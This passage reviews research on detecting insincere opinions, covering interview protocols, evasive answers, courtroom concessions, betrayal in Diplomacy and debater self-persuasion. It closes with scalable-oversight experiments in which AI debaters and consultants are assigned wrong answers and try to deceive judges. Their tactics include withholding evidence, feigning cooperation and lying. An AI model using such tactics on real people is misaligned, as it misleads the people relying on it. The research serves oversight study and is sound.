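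Most research on interviewing suspects concerns what people did, but security officers told Mann, Vrij and colleagues (2023) that they also need to know what people think. *All mouth and trousers?* mentions Usman Khan, who spent eight years in prison for terrorist offences and was regarded as a success story of a rehabilitation programme. He killed two people in London in 2019, less than a year after his release.

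### Arguing for a view and then against it

The interview has three questions. *The Devil's Advocate interview protocol*, from Britain's Centre for Research and Evidence on Security Threats (CREST), illustrates them with Covid vaccinations. The interviewer first asks whether the interviewee is for or against the vaccinations. If she says she is for them, he asks for all the reasons that led her to that opinion. Finally, he asks her to imagine she is against them and give all the reasons she can think of for that view.

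Suppose the inspector tries this on Holt. If she believes the bridge can carry lorries, she should argue well for that view and struggle to argue against it, because people mostly look for and remember reasons for what they already think, a tendency psychologists call confirmation bias. If she privately thinks the bridge would fail, she can answer the last question with her real opinion, and she may have a good deal to say about the bearings.

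*The Devil's Advocate Approach* (Deeb, Vrij and colleagues, 2018) reports that liars' answers for and against their stated view did not differ in length or in how long they took to begin. The 2010 paper had predicted that liars would do better when arguing against their stated view. The group now predicts only that liars will show a smaller difference than truth-tellers. Liars expect to have to defend their stated opinion, so they prepare arguments for it. They may also try to make both answers equally good, because they think inconsistency looks suspicious.

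To measure the difference, raters score both answers, and the researchers calculate

gap = score for arguing in favour − score for arguing against.

A large gap suggests that the speaker is sincere, and a gap near zero suggests that she is lying.

Deeb and colleagues' interviewees rated how difficult it was, from 1 to 7, to argue for their stated view and to argue against it. Truth-tellers rated arguing for it 2.9 and arguing against it 5.3. Liars rated the same tasks 4.6 and 3.8, so they found it somewhat easier to argue for what they really thought.

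### The first experiments

In 2010 the researchers interviewed only 17 truth-tellers and liars. Truth-tellers spoke longer and hesitated less when arguing for their view. Another 25 people watched the interviews and rated the answers. According to the summary by Mann and colleagues, truth-tellers' answers for their view scored 1.59 standard deviations higher for plausibility and 2.16 higher for immediacy (how personal an answer sounds) than their answers against it. The liars' differences were 0.04 and 0.36.

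Deeb and colleagues tested 49 pairs of strangers who shared a strong opinion. In 24 pairs both people told the truth, and in 25 both pretended to hold the opposite view. Each pair could prepare together before an interviewer questioned them separately. In their interviews, the two members of a truth-telling pair had an average of 3.2 arguments in common for their stated view and 1.3 against it, compared with 2.2 and 1.6 for lying pairs.

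This fits the prediction, but the difference between the two patterns was only just statistically significant (p = 0.041). Both kinds of pair had more arguments in common for their stated view than against it, and Deeb and colleagues admit that an interviewer might find the two kinds hard to tell apart. Lying pairs that prepared spent less than four minutes doing so on average.

### Larger experiments and a failure

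Most later experiments share a design. Volunteers, recruited mostly through the researchers' university, fill in a questionnaire about controversial issues. The experimenter picks an issue on which a volunteer has a strong opinion and randomly assigns the volunteer either to defend that opinion or to pretend to hold the opposite one. Volunteers can prepare for as long as they like and believe they may win a voucher if they convince the interviewer. Raters who do not know who is lying then score the interview transcripts for plausibility, immediacy and clarity.

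*Actions speak louder than words* (2022) applied the approach to opinions about protest. Truth-tellers had larger gaps in the quality of their answers, but not in the number of words, details or arguments.

Leal, Vrij and colleagues (2023), in *Combining the Devil's Advocate Approach and Verifiability Approach to Assess Veracity*, interviewed 150 people and found similar differences in quality. They also asked interviewees for anything the interviewer could check, such as social media posts or the names of people who could confirm their opinion. Liars usually offer fewer checkable details than truth-tellers when they describe events. In this study, liars offered an average of 0.84 and truth-tellers 0.92, which is no real difference. Truth-tellers in the 2022 experiment, however, had offered more digital sources than liars. The liars revealed themselves by arguing too well against their stated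 view. When they argued for it, raters found them about as convincing as the truth-tellers.

The approach largely failed in *All mouth and trousers?*. Its 110 participants read about someone who had suffered an injustice and said what protest they would consider appropriate. Liars claimed to accept only much milder action than they really did. Truth-tellers argued better than liars both for and against their stated views, so the difference in quality between their arguments for and against was no larger than the liars'.

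Mann and colleagues blame a change in the wording. They asked participants whether they could think of any arguments against the action, without telling them to look at it as an opponent would. Eighteen truth-tellers and eight liars gave replies that included "no" or "not really", and raters found these replies more plausible than the others. The explanation is reasonable, but the researchers thought of it after seeing the results. If it is right, rephrasing one question can stop the approach from working.

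### Showing an example first

The University of Portsmouth describes a project to widen the difference between truth-tellers and liars by giving interviewees an example before they answer. In Leal, Vrij and colleagues (2025), *In My Opinion You Are Wrong!*, some interviewees first heard someone argue eloquently about an unrelated topic. The researchers scored eloquence by combining plausibility, immediacy and clarity. The average gap in eloquence was larger for truth-tellers than for liars, by 0.55 standard deviations without the example and 0.98 with it.

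Leal, Vrij and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing lying about opinions through extending the devil's advocate interview protocol*, interviewed 171 people. Half first watched an actor give between ten and fifteen arguments for the opinion they were about to state. Truth-tellers who had seen the video scored 5.3 out of 7 for eloquence when they argued for their view, compared with 4.4 for those who had not. Liars scored about 4.2 either way. The researchers had expected truth-tellers to gain more than liars because they had already thought about such arguments and could build on them.

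The table shows how much larger truth-tellers' average gaps were than liars', in standard deviations. Statisticians call this measure Cohen's d.

| Experiment | Plausibility | Immediacy | Clarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Actions speak louder than words* (2022) | 0.47 | 0.48 | 0.35 |
| Leal and colleagues (2023), with checkable sources | 0.51 | 0.38 | 0.48 |
| *All mouth and trousers?* (2023), simplified question | no clear difference | no clear difference | no clear difference |
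| Leal and colleagues (2026), without the example | 0.52 | 0.30 | 0.40 |
| Leal and colleagues (2026), with the example | 1.06 | 0.81 | 1.01 |

With the original style of question and no example, the difference in plausibility is about half a standard deviation each time. The evidence that an example helps is weaker than the last two rows suggest, because the direct test of whether it changed the difference between truth-tellers and liars was not statistically significant (p = 0.069). *Use of the Model Statement in Determining the Veracity of Opinions* (2024) found no benefit from an example on an unrelated topic. Its 93 participants discussed strikes in two interviews a week apart, lying in one and telling the truth in the other. Raters again found the truthful statements more plausible.

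### How many liars a judge would catch

The 2026 paper converts effect sizes into estimates of accuracy, and equates a d of 0.5 with 69% correct and a d of 0.8 with 79%. These estimates are too high. They are really the share of truth-tellers who would score above the average liar, and about half of the liars would score above the average liar too. If there are as many liars as truth-tellers and their scores form bell curves of equal width, the best accuracy a judge can achieve is

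Φ(d / 2).

This comes to 60% for a d of 0.5 and 66% for a d of 0.8. A judge who used the raters' plausibility scores would be right about 60% of the time without the example and about 70% with it. Judges who only read or watch are right about 54% of the time (see "Whether people can tell by reading or watching"). The improvement is too small to justify accusing anyone, because if one speaker in ten were lying, only about 14% of the speakers the judge flagged would be lying without the example, and about 20% with it.

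CREST is more optimistic and tells practitioners that the differences are "large enough to be detected with the naked eye". But that claim is based on effect sizes that come mostly from raters who could study a transcript, while an interviewer has to listen and think of questions at the same time. When a second team in the 2026 experiment rated videos instead, the difference in eloquence gaps was 0.63, compared with 0.72 from transcripts. In 2023 Leal and colleagues acknowledged that they had not asked observers to pick out the liars, and said this would make the test more realistic.

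### What the raters may be responding to

Plausibility has been the most reliable cue to a false opinion, followed by immediacy and clarity. Counting supporting arguments has not worked. Mann and colleagues note that, across four experiments on false opinions, truth-tellers gave more supporting arguments than liars in one, fewer in another and about the same number in the other two. Results from 2026 again showed no difference in number. This is disappointing for judges who hope to rely on structure, because they could easily count the arguments on each side from a transcript.

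Two signs expected to be more common among liars were also poor indicators. Liars did not use more stock phrases, and raters found their arguments only slightly more predictable. Raters also found native English speakers more predictable than other participants, so a judge who relied on predictability would suspect native speakers more often. Passion was a better indicator, with a difference of 0.96 in the 2026 experiment, but raters judged it from video, and it depends on demeanour as well as argument.

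The definition of plausibility causes another difficulty. Raters score whether an answer sounds "reasonable and genuine" and is full enough to be convincing, so they are already judging sincerity to some extent. The scores show that raters' impressions contain useful information, but not which features of the argument produced those impressions.

The positions that people defend may also affect the results. Liars in most of these experiments claim the opposite of what they think, so if most volunteers support Covid vaccinations, most of those who claim to oppose them are lying. If raters find arguments for vaccination more plausible, they will tend to give truth-tellers higher scores for arguing in favour of their stated view, and liars higher scores for arguing against theirs. This would produce the predicted difference even if belief had no effect on how well people argue. In 2023 Leal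 and colleagues matched truth-tellers and liars by topic, but this removes the problem only if the two groups also claimed the same opinions. Comparing truth-tellers and liars who claimed the same opinion would show how much of the difference comes from belief.

### Practised liars and sincere experts

Leal and colleagues (2026) acknowledge that all the research on the approach comes from one laboratory, and they advise some caution. They add that there is no other method for detecting lies about opinions, and leave practitioners to decide whether to use this one. The group registered its hypotheses in advance for several experiments, which makes selective reporting harder, but an independent team could still get different results. The lack of an alternative is a poor reason to use a test that would wrongly flag so many honest people.

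Real liars may be better prepared than the volunteers. Deeb and colleagues mention an al-Qaeda manual that lists questions commonly asked at airports and tells members to rehearse their answers. The researchers expect rehearsal to make the approach work better, because a practised liar would argue both sides equally well while an honest person would not.

That is plausible only if the liar does not know how the test works, because a liar who does can deliberately argue badly against her stated view. Six of the 64 liars who reported using a strategy in the 2026 experiment said that they had pretended to be confused at this point, although nobody had warned them about the question. Only two of the 84 liars said that they had tried to be consistent, which fits poorly with the theory that liars aim for two equally good answers. Leal and colleagues reply that liars may try to be consistent without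 reporting it, or that preparing arguments for the false opinion may have the same effect.

The approach also assumes that sincere people have neglected the other side. Leal and colleagues expect it to work best with people who hold strong opinions, and less well with those who consider an issue from several sides. In a dispute between experts, a small gap may show only that a speaker knows the subject well. A sincere engineer who has spent weeks studying the bearings should be able to explain both why they look dangerous and why she thinks they will hold. Her gap would be small, and the inspector might take her for a liar. Trained advocates and competitive debaters would cause the same problem, since they practise arguing both sides whatever they believe.

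Leal and colleagues suggest one reason false opinions might still be easier to detect than false accounts of events. Someone lying about an event can tell a mostly true story and change one detail, whereas someone lying about an opinion has to present a wholly false one. But a speaker like Holt can defend a false opinion without saying anything she disbelieves.

### Whether liars contradict themselves

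Judges can also ask a speaker to repeat her account and look for contradictions. Deeb and colleagues cite research in which liars were at least as consistent as truth-tellers, although many practitioners believe that honest people are more consistent. Liars rehearse their story and try to stick to it, while an honest person who recalls the event afresh each time may add some details and forget others.

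Some kinds of questioning make liars less consistent while leaving truth-tellers largely unaffected. Deeb and colleagues list unexpected questions, changes in the form of the questions, and techniques that make the interview mentally tiring, such as asking for events in reverse order. For example, two people with a false alibi may have agreed on what they ate at a restaurant but not on where they sat, while an honest pair can answer from memory.

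What consistency indicates depends on the questions asked. Consistent answers to a predictable question, even one asked several times, are weak evidence of honesty because liars prepare for such questions. A contradiction is more informative when the speaker could not have rehearsed the answer. In the Devil's Advocate approach, the speaker argues for a stated opinion and then against it, and answers of equal quality count as evidence of lying.

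Unexpected questions may be less effective at exposing false opinions than false alibis. Mann and colleagues point out that anyone who has heard an opinion can easily claim it as her own, whereas an invented event has to fit a time and place. If the inspector asks Holt an unexpected question about why she trusts the bridge, she can make up a new reason without contradicting anything she has said.

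### Holding back what the judge knows

Interviewers who have evidence can use it to produce contradictions. In a technique called the strategic use of evidence, the interviewer withholds it until the speaker has committed to an account. The technique relies on the tendency of liars to leave out damaging information, particularly when they do not know what the interviewer has, whereas honest people tend to be forthcoming about it.

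Suppose the inspector has an email in which Holt told a colleague that the bearings worried her. If he shows it to her at once, she can prepare an explanation that fits it. So he first asks what she thought of the inspection, and then whether she has ever doubted that the bridge could carry lorries. If she once had doubts and sincerely overcame them, she can say so and explain what changed her mind. If she is hiding her opinion, she may deny ever having had doubts. When the inspector then shows her the email, it contradicts her denial, and she may contradict herself again in trying to explain it.

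Mann and colleagues report that reviews combining many studies support treating contradictions as signs of lying, whether a statement contradicts the evidence or itself. Research on repeated accounts gives much weaker support for treating inconsistency in general as a sign of lying. An opponent in a dispute could use the same method, as the prosecutor does in Governatori and colleagues' example of the stolen identity card.

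However, the interviewer needs independent evidence, which Mann and colleagues say is often missing. A judge therefore cannot use the method to detect insincerity from structure alone, but if she already has such evidence, the method can produce a contradiction that anyone can see in the transcript.

The evidence must also concern what Holt believed. If the inspector has only a record that Holt borrowed the inspection file, he can catch her falsely denying that she read it. But she might have denied it because the file was embarrassing, while still believing that the bridge was safe. The email is better evidence because it records what she thought. An honest change of mind could explain the email, but not her claim that she had never had any doubts.

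## Evasive answers, concessions and what they reveal

A speaker can avoid contradicting herself by not answering the question. When Marsh asked whether any engineer had approved the bridge for thirty tonnes, Holt replied that lorries had crossed it for decades. Evasive answers help a judge detect insincerity only if the judge notices them and insincere speakers give more of them than sincere speakers do. Researchers have tested the first condition far more thoroughly than the second.

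### Listeners who miss a dodge

In *The Artful Dodger*, Rogers and Norton (2011) showed 333 people a four-minute clip of a mock political debate. The second speaker always gave the same answer, about universal health care. Some viewers heard the moderator ask him about health care, and others heard a question about illegal drugs. Viewers then picked which of four questions they thought the moderator had asked.

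When the question matched the answer, 85% of participants chose the correct question. When it did not, only 45% did, and 40% believed the moderator had asked about health care. The answer itself was clear, since 94% of a separate group who simply read it said it belonged to a question about health care.

Viewers did much better when something drew their attention to the question. The table gives the results for viewers who saw the speaker dodge. The last two rows come from a later experiment with the same clips.

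| What viewers were told or shown | Share who recalled the real question |
|---|---|
| Told to consider how much they liked the speakers | 25% |
| Given no particular task | 39% |
| Told to check whether the speakers answered | 69% |
| Question not on the screen during the answer | 39% |
| Question on the screen during the answer | 88% |

Viewers given no particular task did about as badly as those considering whether they liked the speakers. Rogers and Norton infer that people normally listen to a stranger to form an impression of him, which leaves little attention for checking relevance.

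Listeners also noticed when the answer strayed far enough from the question. In an audio version, the speaker gave the same answer about health care to different questions. When the question was about drugs, 54% of listeners recalled it, compared with 70% when it was about the War on Terror. Listeners' trust and liking for him averaged 3.5 on a six-point scale when he answered the question he was asked. That rating fell only slightly, to 3.3, after the dodge about drugs, but fell to 2.8 after the more obvious dodge about the War on Terror.

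In a third experiment, the speaker answered the real question in the same words as before, but with pauses and "um"s. Listeners rated him 2.8, below the 3.2 they gave him for fluently answering a different question. A judge who relies on her general impression may therefore prefer a fluent speaker who dodges the question to a hesitant one who is trying to answer it.

These results suggest that judges would notice evasion more easily from a transcript, because they can look back at the question. But Rogers and Norton measured whether listeners remembered the question, not whether they thought the speaker was insincere, and the speaker was following a script. Their experiments show when people notice evasion, but to learn what evasion indicates, researchers would need to compare speakers whose beliefs they know.

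### Labelling evasive answers in interviews

Researchers have also tried to teach computers to recognise evasion. In *SemEval-2026 Task 6*, Thomas, Filandrianos and colleagues (2026) report on a competition to classify answers from interviews with four American presidents, from George W. Bush to Joe Biden. The training data, which the team published in 2024, contains 3,445 pairs of questions and answers from 287 interviews, with each multi-part question split into its parts.

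Human annotators gave every answer one of nine labels, which fall into three classes. The table follows the scheme as described in *ttda704 at SemEval-2026 Task 6* (2026), a paper by one of the competing teams.

| Class | Labels |
|---|---|
| Clear reply | Explicit |
| Ambivalent | Implicit, general, dodging, deflection, partial answer |
| Clear non-reply | Declining to answer, claiming ignorance, asking for clarification |

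In the training data, 59% of answers are ambivalent, 31% are clear replies and 10% are clear non-replies, according to *Duluth at SemEval-2026 Task 6* (2026).

To measure agreement, the team had three annotators label the same 317 answers. They used Fleiss' kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. Annotators almost always agreed on whether an answer was a clear reply or a clear non-reply (0.97). They agreed less when one of the two classes was ambivalent (0.65 to 0.71), and less still on some finer distinctions, such as whether an answer was general or implicit (0.43).

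One annotator might call Holt's remark about the decades of traffic a deflection, for example, because it changes the subject from engineers to history. Another might call it implicit, because it suggests that nobody has ever needed an engineer's approval. Both readings are reasonable, and neither depends on what Holt believes about the bridge.

The competition scored programs by macro-F1, which runs from 0 to 1. For each label, it combines the share of relevant answers a program finds with how often the program is right when it uses the label, then averages across labels. The best program scored 0.89 on the three classes but only 0.68 on the nine labels, no better than a model the organisers supplied for comparison. The runner-up on the nine labels scored 0.61. The scoring was lenient, because a program got credit if it matched any of the annotators.

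The winning program, which used a large language model, first identified which of the nine labels applied, then derived the class from that label. This suggests that a judge, too, may find it easier to identify how an answer handles the question than to decide whether it is evasive. *PolERo* (2026) has since applied a similar approach to 3,574 answers in Romanian, because politicians elsewhere may evade questions differently.

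None of these labels records whether a speaker was sincere. The annotators did not know what the presidents privately thought, and Thomas and colleagues warn against using the labels for "certifying whether a politician is being truthful or deceptive". An honest "I don't know" is still a clear non-reply. Ferracane, Durrett and colleagues (2021), in *Did they answer?*, did ask annotators whether witnesses at congressional hearings meant to answer honestly or to deceive, but this recorded only the annotators' impressions.

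### Why sincere speakers dodge

Evasion often depends more on the question than on the speaker. In *Political Equivocation* (1988), the psychologist Janet Bavelas and her colleagues argued that people equivocate when every direct answer would have bad consequences for them. A minister who sincerely supports a tax rise may still dodge a question about it because saying yes would lose votes and she does not want to lie by saying no.

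Thomas and colleagues cite research by Peter Bull, who found that politicians explicitly answered only 39–46% of questions in televised interviews, while people outside politics clearly answered 70–89%.

These figures limit how much a dodge can reveal. Suppose that one politician in ten is insincere and dodges every question, the most favourable case for detection. If all politicians face the same number of questions and together dodge 57% of them, the insincere ones account for at most

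0.10 / 0.57 ≈ 18%

of the dodges. A judge who treated each dodge as a sign of insincerity would be wrong more than four times out of five. Among people who dodge only 20% of questions, the same calculation gives 50%, so evasion could be much more informative in settings where sincere people usually answer. Both figures are upper limits, and the real ones could be no higher than the 10% base rate.

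A judge can learn more by reducing the penalty for an honest answer. The inspector could tell Holt that he will not count a lack of formal approval against her, and then ask again whether any engineer approved the bridge. If she still talks about decades of traffic, fear of that penalty is a less likely explanation. She might be hiding her opinion of the bearings, or protecting her employer from some other embarrassment.

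The student debates that Gamba and colleagues ran would allow a direct test of whether pretending affects how often debaters dodge questions. Annotators could label the answers without knowing who was pretending, and the researchers could then compare the groups.

### Conceding in order to seem credible

Speakers who concede a point usually want the judge to notice, unlike those who dodge one. Many lawyers make concessions deliberately. *Playing with Fire* (Stanchi, 2008) describes a long dispute in the American legal profession about whether to volunteer damaging information. One side recommends conceding points that do not threaten the final goal, because this makes the advocate seem reasonable. The legal scholar Geoffrey Hazard advised making the greatest concession still consistent with winning. Holt follows the milder version of this advice when she concedes the railings and the approach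 road.

Other lawyers think concessions backfire. Under what they call sponsorship theory, jurors assume each lawyer presents the best case she can, so they give extra weight to any bad fact she raises herself. In a 1972 survey of lawyers in Washington, D.C., 93% said they would not disclose an unfavourable legal authority that the other side had not cited.

Communication researchers have compared the persuasiveness of one-sided messages, which give only supporting arguments, with that of two-sided messages, which also mention opposing ones. *How to Handle Opposing Arguments in Persuasive Messages* is Daniel O'Keefe's 1999 meta-analysis of these experiments. O'Keefe and Hoeken reanalysed its 107 studies, which had 20,111 participants, in *Message Design Choices Don't Make Much Difference to Persuasiveness* (2021). The average correlation between using a two-sided message and persuading people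 was practically zero (−0.002). They would expect the correlations in 95% of similar studies to fall within a wide range, from −0.28 to 0.27.

The average hides a difference between messages that rebut the opposing argument and messages that merely mention it. Outside advertising, two-sided messages with a rebuttal persuaded people better than one-sided messages, and those without a rebuttal did worse. Stanchi also reports O'Keefe's findings on how credible the speaker seemed, compared with someone who gave a one-sided message:

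| Topic | Opposing point raised and rebutted | Opposing point raised and left standing |
|---|---|---|
| Political and social issues | More credible | No clear difference |
| Advertising | No clear difference | More credible |

Stanchi suggests that audiences distrust a seller's rebuttals but give the seller credit for admitting a fault. Holt argues for a company that wants to use the bridge, so she may resemble an advertiser more than a campaigner. If so, she gains most by admitting that the railings need paint and saying no more about it.

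### Raising the damaging fact first

Trial lawyers call it "stealing thunder" when an advocate reveals a damaging fact before the opponent can. In *The Effects of Stealing Thunder in Criminal and Civil Trials* (1993), Williams, Bourgeois and Croyle gave mock jurors different versions of a criminal trial. In one, the prosecutor revealed a damaging fact about the defendant, and in another the defence lawyer revealed it first. The fact did less harm when the defence revealed it first, apparently because jurors then found the defence more credible. A simulated civil trial gave a similar result.

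*Stealing Thunder as a Courtroom Tactic Revisited* (Dolnik, Case and Williams, 2003) found that the advantage shrank when the opposing lawyer told jurors that the defence had used this tactic on them. An opponent can therefore help the judge discount a concession, even if neither of them knows whether the advocate believes her case.

Early disclosure can also affect how the judge receives later arguments. People who hear a weak version of an objection together with its rebuttal tend to resist the objection when an opponent makes it, an effect psychologists call inoculation. Stanchi describes an election study in which the protection extended to attacks on subjects the first message had not mentioned, although it weakened over the following weeks. If the same thing happens in a planning dispute, Holt might make the inspector less receptive to what Marsh says about the bearings by first raising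 and answering a minor worry about the deck.

### Why credibility does not separate the two kinds of speaker

Because these experiments vary what a speaker concedes but not whether she believes her case, they can test whether concessions make her seem more credible but not whether she deserves that credibility.

Suppose half of sincere advocates and half of insincere ones concede a minor point. A concession may make the judge trust an advocate more, but it should not change her estimate of whether that advocate is sincere. Now suppose insincere advocates have studied the research and 60% of them concede a point, while the figure for sincere advocates is still 50%. If the two kinds are equally common, about 55% of those who concede are insincere. A concession would then be weak evidence of insincerity, even though it made the advocate seem more credible.

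If an easy concession works for sincere speakers, insincere ones will soon make it too, since any advocate can learn the tactic from a trial manual. The same thing happens in the model in which biased experts concede just enough to pass as honest.

A speaker's refusals to concede are also hard to interpret. Holt admits nothing about the bearings, but she would do the same if she sincerely believed that they would hold. The inspector could ask why she believes this, but a well-prepared insincere advocate may have reasons ready.

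### Hidden aims in Diplomacy

An advocate usually hides her opinion for an hour or two, but players of the board game Diplomacy hide their plans from allies for much longer. Seven players each control a European power, negotiate in private, and then reveal their moves at the same time. The rules don't require them to keep their promises, so a player may recommend a joint attack while planning to invade the ally who agrees to it.

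Niculae, Kumar and colleagues (2015), in *Linguistic Harbingers of Betrayal*, compared alliances in online games that ended in betrayal with similar alliances that lasted. Before a betrayal, the balance between the partners in positivity, politeness and discussion of future plans tended to change suddenly. A program that used features like these could tell the two kinds of alliance apart 57% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, while the victims had gone on trusting their partners.

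This is weak evidence about structure. Positivity and politeness are mostly matters of tone, and only the discussion of plans concerns what the partners proposed to each other. The moves also show when a player attacked, but not when he decided to. A player who meant to keep his promises and changed his mind only on the last turn would count as a betrayer, although his earlier messages were sincere.

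In *It Takes Two to Lie* (2020), Peskov, Cheng and colleagues asked players to mark each message as true or false when they sent it, and recipients to mark whether they believed it. Fewer than 5% of the 17,289 messages they collected were lies.

Players rarely recognised these lies. On a scale from 0 to 1 that rewards both finding lies and avoiding false accusations, they scored little more than 0.2. A program that considered the preceding conversation and the players' relative strength did nearly as well. However, the players' score was a low standard to match, and information about their relative strength comes from the board rather than the conversation.

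Lies were rare, which partly explains these results. Many accusations would be false, and a player who constantly accuses his allies soon loses them. The players were not good at detecting lies even though they knew one another's interests and had long conversations to examine, which readers of short statements do not.

### Debaters who come to believe their side

The Diplomacy players knew when they were lying, but a speaker who argues for an assigned position may become less sure of what she thinks. *Self-Persuasion* (Schwardmann, Tripodi and van der Weele, 2022) studied this at international debating competitions, where organisers randomly assign experienced debaters to argue for or against a topical motion.

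Because debaters were randomly assigned to sides, the two groups should have had the same beliefs on average before they learned which side they would argue for, so any later difference beyond chance must come from the assignment. The researchers asked about facts related to the motion and paid debaters for accurate answers, which gave them a reason not to repeat their side's case out of loyalty.

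Debaters' factual beliefs moved towards the side they had to defend, and they became more confident in that side's position. According to *Self-Persuasion* (2019), an earlier version of the study, they also became more willing to donate to causes aligned with their side. The shifts were smaller than in laboratory experiments, but they persisted after an hour of argument with the other side, and even when the reward for accuracy was ten times larger.

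Debaters learned their sides only shortly before the debate, and preparing the case was enough to shift their beliefs. Some who disagreed with their side when it was drawn may therefore have been less insincere by the time they first spoke. Many of the pretenders in Gamba and colleagues' student debates shifted in the same way.

Researchers who record opinions only before the draw will therefore underrate a judge. Take the weak judge who flags 60% of insincere speakers and 50% of sincere ones. If 30% of the supposedly insincere debaters have come to believe their case before speaking, she flags only half of that group, and her apparent hit rate falls to

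0.7 × 60% + 0.3 × 50% = 57%.

The judge's measured d-prime drops from 0.25 to about 0.18, although she recognises disbelief as well as before. The 30% is only an illustration, because Schwardmann and colleagues found average shifts in belief, not complete conversions. A debater who moves slightly towards her side may still reject it. But even a partial shift could weaken any traces of her disbelief, since she has less to hide and fewer of her own objections to avoid.

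Researchers could reduce this problem by measuring beliefs again just before and just after the debate. A judge in a real dispute rarely has even one such measurement. Holt may have doubted the bridge when she first read the file and come to trust it over a month of preparing the company's case. If the inspector then concludes that she is sincere, he is right, but her belief is weak evidence about the bearings because she formed it while arguing for the side her employer chose.

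## Judge accuracy in AI debates where one side is assigned the wrong answer

Experiments on AI debate usually measure how often the judge picks the right answer, not how often she spots the insincere party. The two are connected if both debaters know the right answer, but most researchers have not checked what the debaters believe. ("AI debaters arguing against their own measured beliefs" covers an exception, by Carro and colleagues, whose design could not measure judge accuracy.)

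Michael and colleagues asked debaters after each debate how correct the official answer was. The debaters, who had studied the evidence, rated it wrong or merely arguable about 13% of the time, so some who defended a "wrong" answer may have believed it.

### Questions about a hidden story

Many of these experiments use QuALITY, a collection of hard comprehension questions about long stories. In 2022, Alicia Parrish and colleagues were the first to try it, in *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* and a two-turn sequel. Judges could look at the story for 90 seconds and read short arguments for two answers, with at most one rebuttal. The arguments did not significantly improve their accuracy.

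Michael and colleagues suspected that those judges had relied on skimming the story, so they hid it completely from their own judges and had software mark the debaters' quotations as genuine. The 19 participants, most of them university debaters, took turns as debaters and judges. They also held consultancies, in which a single expert argues for one answer. Judges chose the right answer in 84% of 154 debates and 74% of 96 consultancies (p = 0.04). When GPT-4 replaced the human experts, judges were right in 78% of 87 debates and 80% of 76 consultancies. GPT-4 quoted about a third as much new text as the human debaters and was worse at answering its opponent.

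Judges also said how confident they were. Their score for each session was

log₂(p) − 0.05t,

where p is the probability they gave to the right answer at the end and t is the number of times they asked for another round. A judge who stopped at once and called it even would score −1. The average was −0.89 in human debates and −1.24 in human consultancies. By this measure, judges would have done better to guess than to question a human consultant, because they spent several rounds on it and were sometimes confidently wrong.

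Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, got better results from AI debaters. They had GPT-4-Turbo write several versions of each argument and used the most persuasive. Human judges were right 88% of the time after a debate, 78% after a consultancy, and 60% with no expert to help them. AI judges were right 76%, 54% and 48% of the time, respectively.

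Debate helped judges less when they could see the same material as the debaters. *On Scalable Oversight with Weak LLMs Judging Strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) included mathematics, coding and logic problems in which nothing was hidden from the judges. AI judges who followed a debate on these problems were not consistently more accurate than judges who answered the question themselves.

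### How wrong answers won

The debaters in Michael and colleagues' experiment met regularly to discuss what had gone wrong, so their tactics are unusually well documented. When a judge asked a dishonest consultant for evidence on the other side, he could reply that the story contained none. He could also pretend to cooperate, especially once the judge became suspicious. Judges learned to ask for longer versions of quotations, or for passages from parts of the story that the consultant had not mentioned. They also described the rival account to him and asked him to disprove it, hoping he would contradict himself.

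Dishonest human consultants deceived the judge 40% of the time. The researchers examined every wrong decision, about 25 in each set-up, and often found more than one cause. In 52% of the consultancies judged wrongly, the judge had failed to get the key evidence out of the consultant. In the debates judged wrongly, the most common problem was that the honest debater had used the evidence badly (46%). Judges also overlooked a clear argument from the honest side (38%), followed a false intuition that the dishonest debater had encouraged (29%), or stopped after one round, before anyone could answer a lie (25%).

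The researchers did not tell judges to penalise lies, but judges usually turned firmly against a debater they had caught in an obvious lie. This sometimes led them to the wrong answer. In one debate, the dishonest debater persuaded the judge that the honest one had lied, and in another, the honest debater had misread the story. At least once, the debater with the right answer decided that lying was the best way to win, so a judge could have identified the lie correctly and still chosen the wrong side.

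GPT-4 was much easier to catch arguing for the wrong answer than a human consultant was. Judges rejected its answer in 87% of the consultancies where it was wrong, but accepted it in only 74% of those where it was right. Michael and colleagues suggest that judges sometimes caught GPT-4 in a clumsy lie or got it to make a good case for the other answer. An honest consultant could not show its honesty as clearly, so some doubt always remained.

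If rejecting a consultant's answer counts as judging him insincere, the judges' hit rate is 87% and their false-alarm rate is 26%, which gives a d-prime of about 1.8. People judging whether strangers are lying have a d-prime of about 0.24. This comparison overstates the judges' ability to detect insincerity, because they could also use quotations from the story to work out the answer. GPT-4 in 2023 argued poorly for wrong answers, partly because its developer had trained it to be honest, so judges might detect a more skilled model less often.

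### Judges who already have an opinion

Judges had no opinions about the stories in QuALITY because the stories are fiction. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) chose COVID-19, a subject on which people disagree strongly. They recruited 34 people with mainstream views about it and 34 sceptics to judge specific claims on topics such as how well homemade masks work. Two copies of GPT-4o argued for three rounds, citing sources, and the judge could question them.

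Judges' accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% over 448 debates and fell from 61.4% to 60.0% over 448 consultancies. The ten-point difference in final accuracy was statistically significant (p < 0.01). Judges with mainstream views accounted for most of the difference, since they did worse after a consultancy than before. Sceptics reached 69.0% with debate and 64.3% with consultancy, a gap that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.2).

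Rahman and colleagues also break down their consultancy results by whether the consultant was right. Their figures imply that judges ended up agreeing with 84% of the consultants who were right but rejected only 37% of those who were wrong. Judges who started with the right answer switched to the wrong one about half the time when the consultant argued for it.

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* used less familiar topics in science and technology. In one debate, a copy of Claude Opus 4.5 argued that the United States had banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s. Another copy argued that the government had only funded research and then concluded that such aircraft were not viable. The first copy pointed out that Concorde had entered commercial service in 1976. Judges had been told not to look anything up, so they could not check this claim.

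Among 92 people who read a debate, accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% (p = 0.028). Nineteen of them switched from the wrong answer to the right one, and four switched the other way. Among 80 people who questioned a consultant, 16 switched to the right answer and 18 to the wrong one, so accuracy fell from 51.3% to 48.8%. Their average confidence still rose, from 57 to 73 on a 100-point scale.

The 16-point gain probably overstates what debate achieved. The first group started well below 50%, so its members might have improved a little just by guessing again, and with only 92 people, 57.6% is not clearly better than chance. Two more groups, of 127 and 105 people, also read a debate and judged it alone before discussing it with others. Across all 324 people, accuracy rose from 48% to 59%, which is clearly above chance. But the difference between 59% and the 49% after consultancy could be luck,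 because so few people took part in consultancies.

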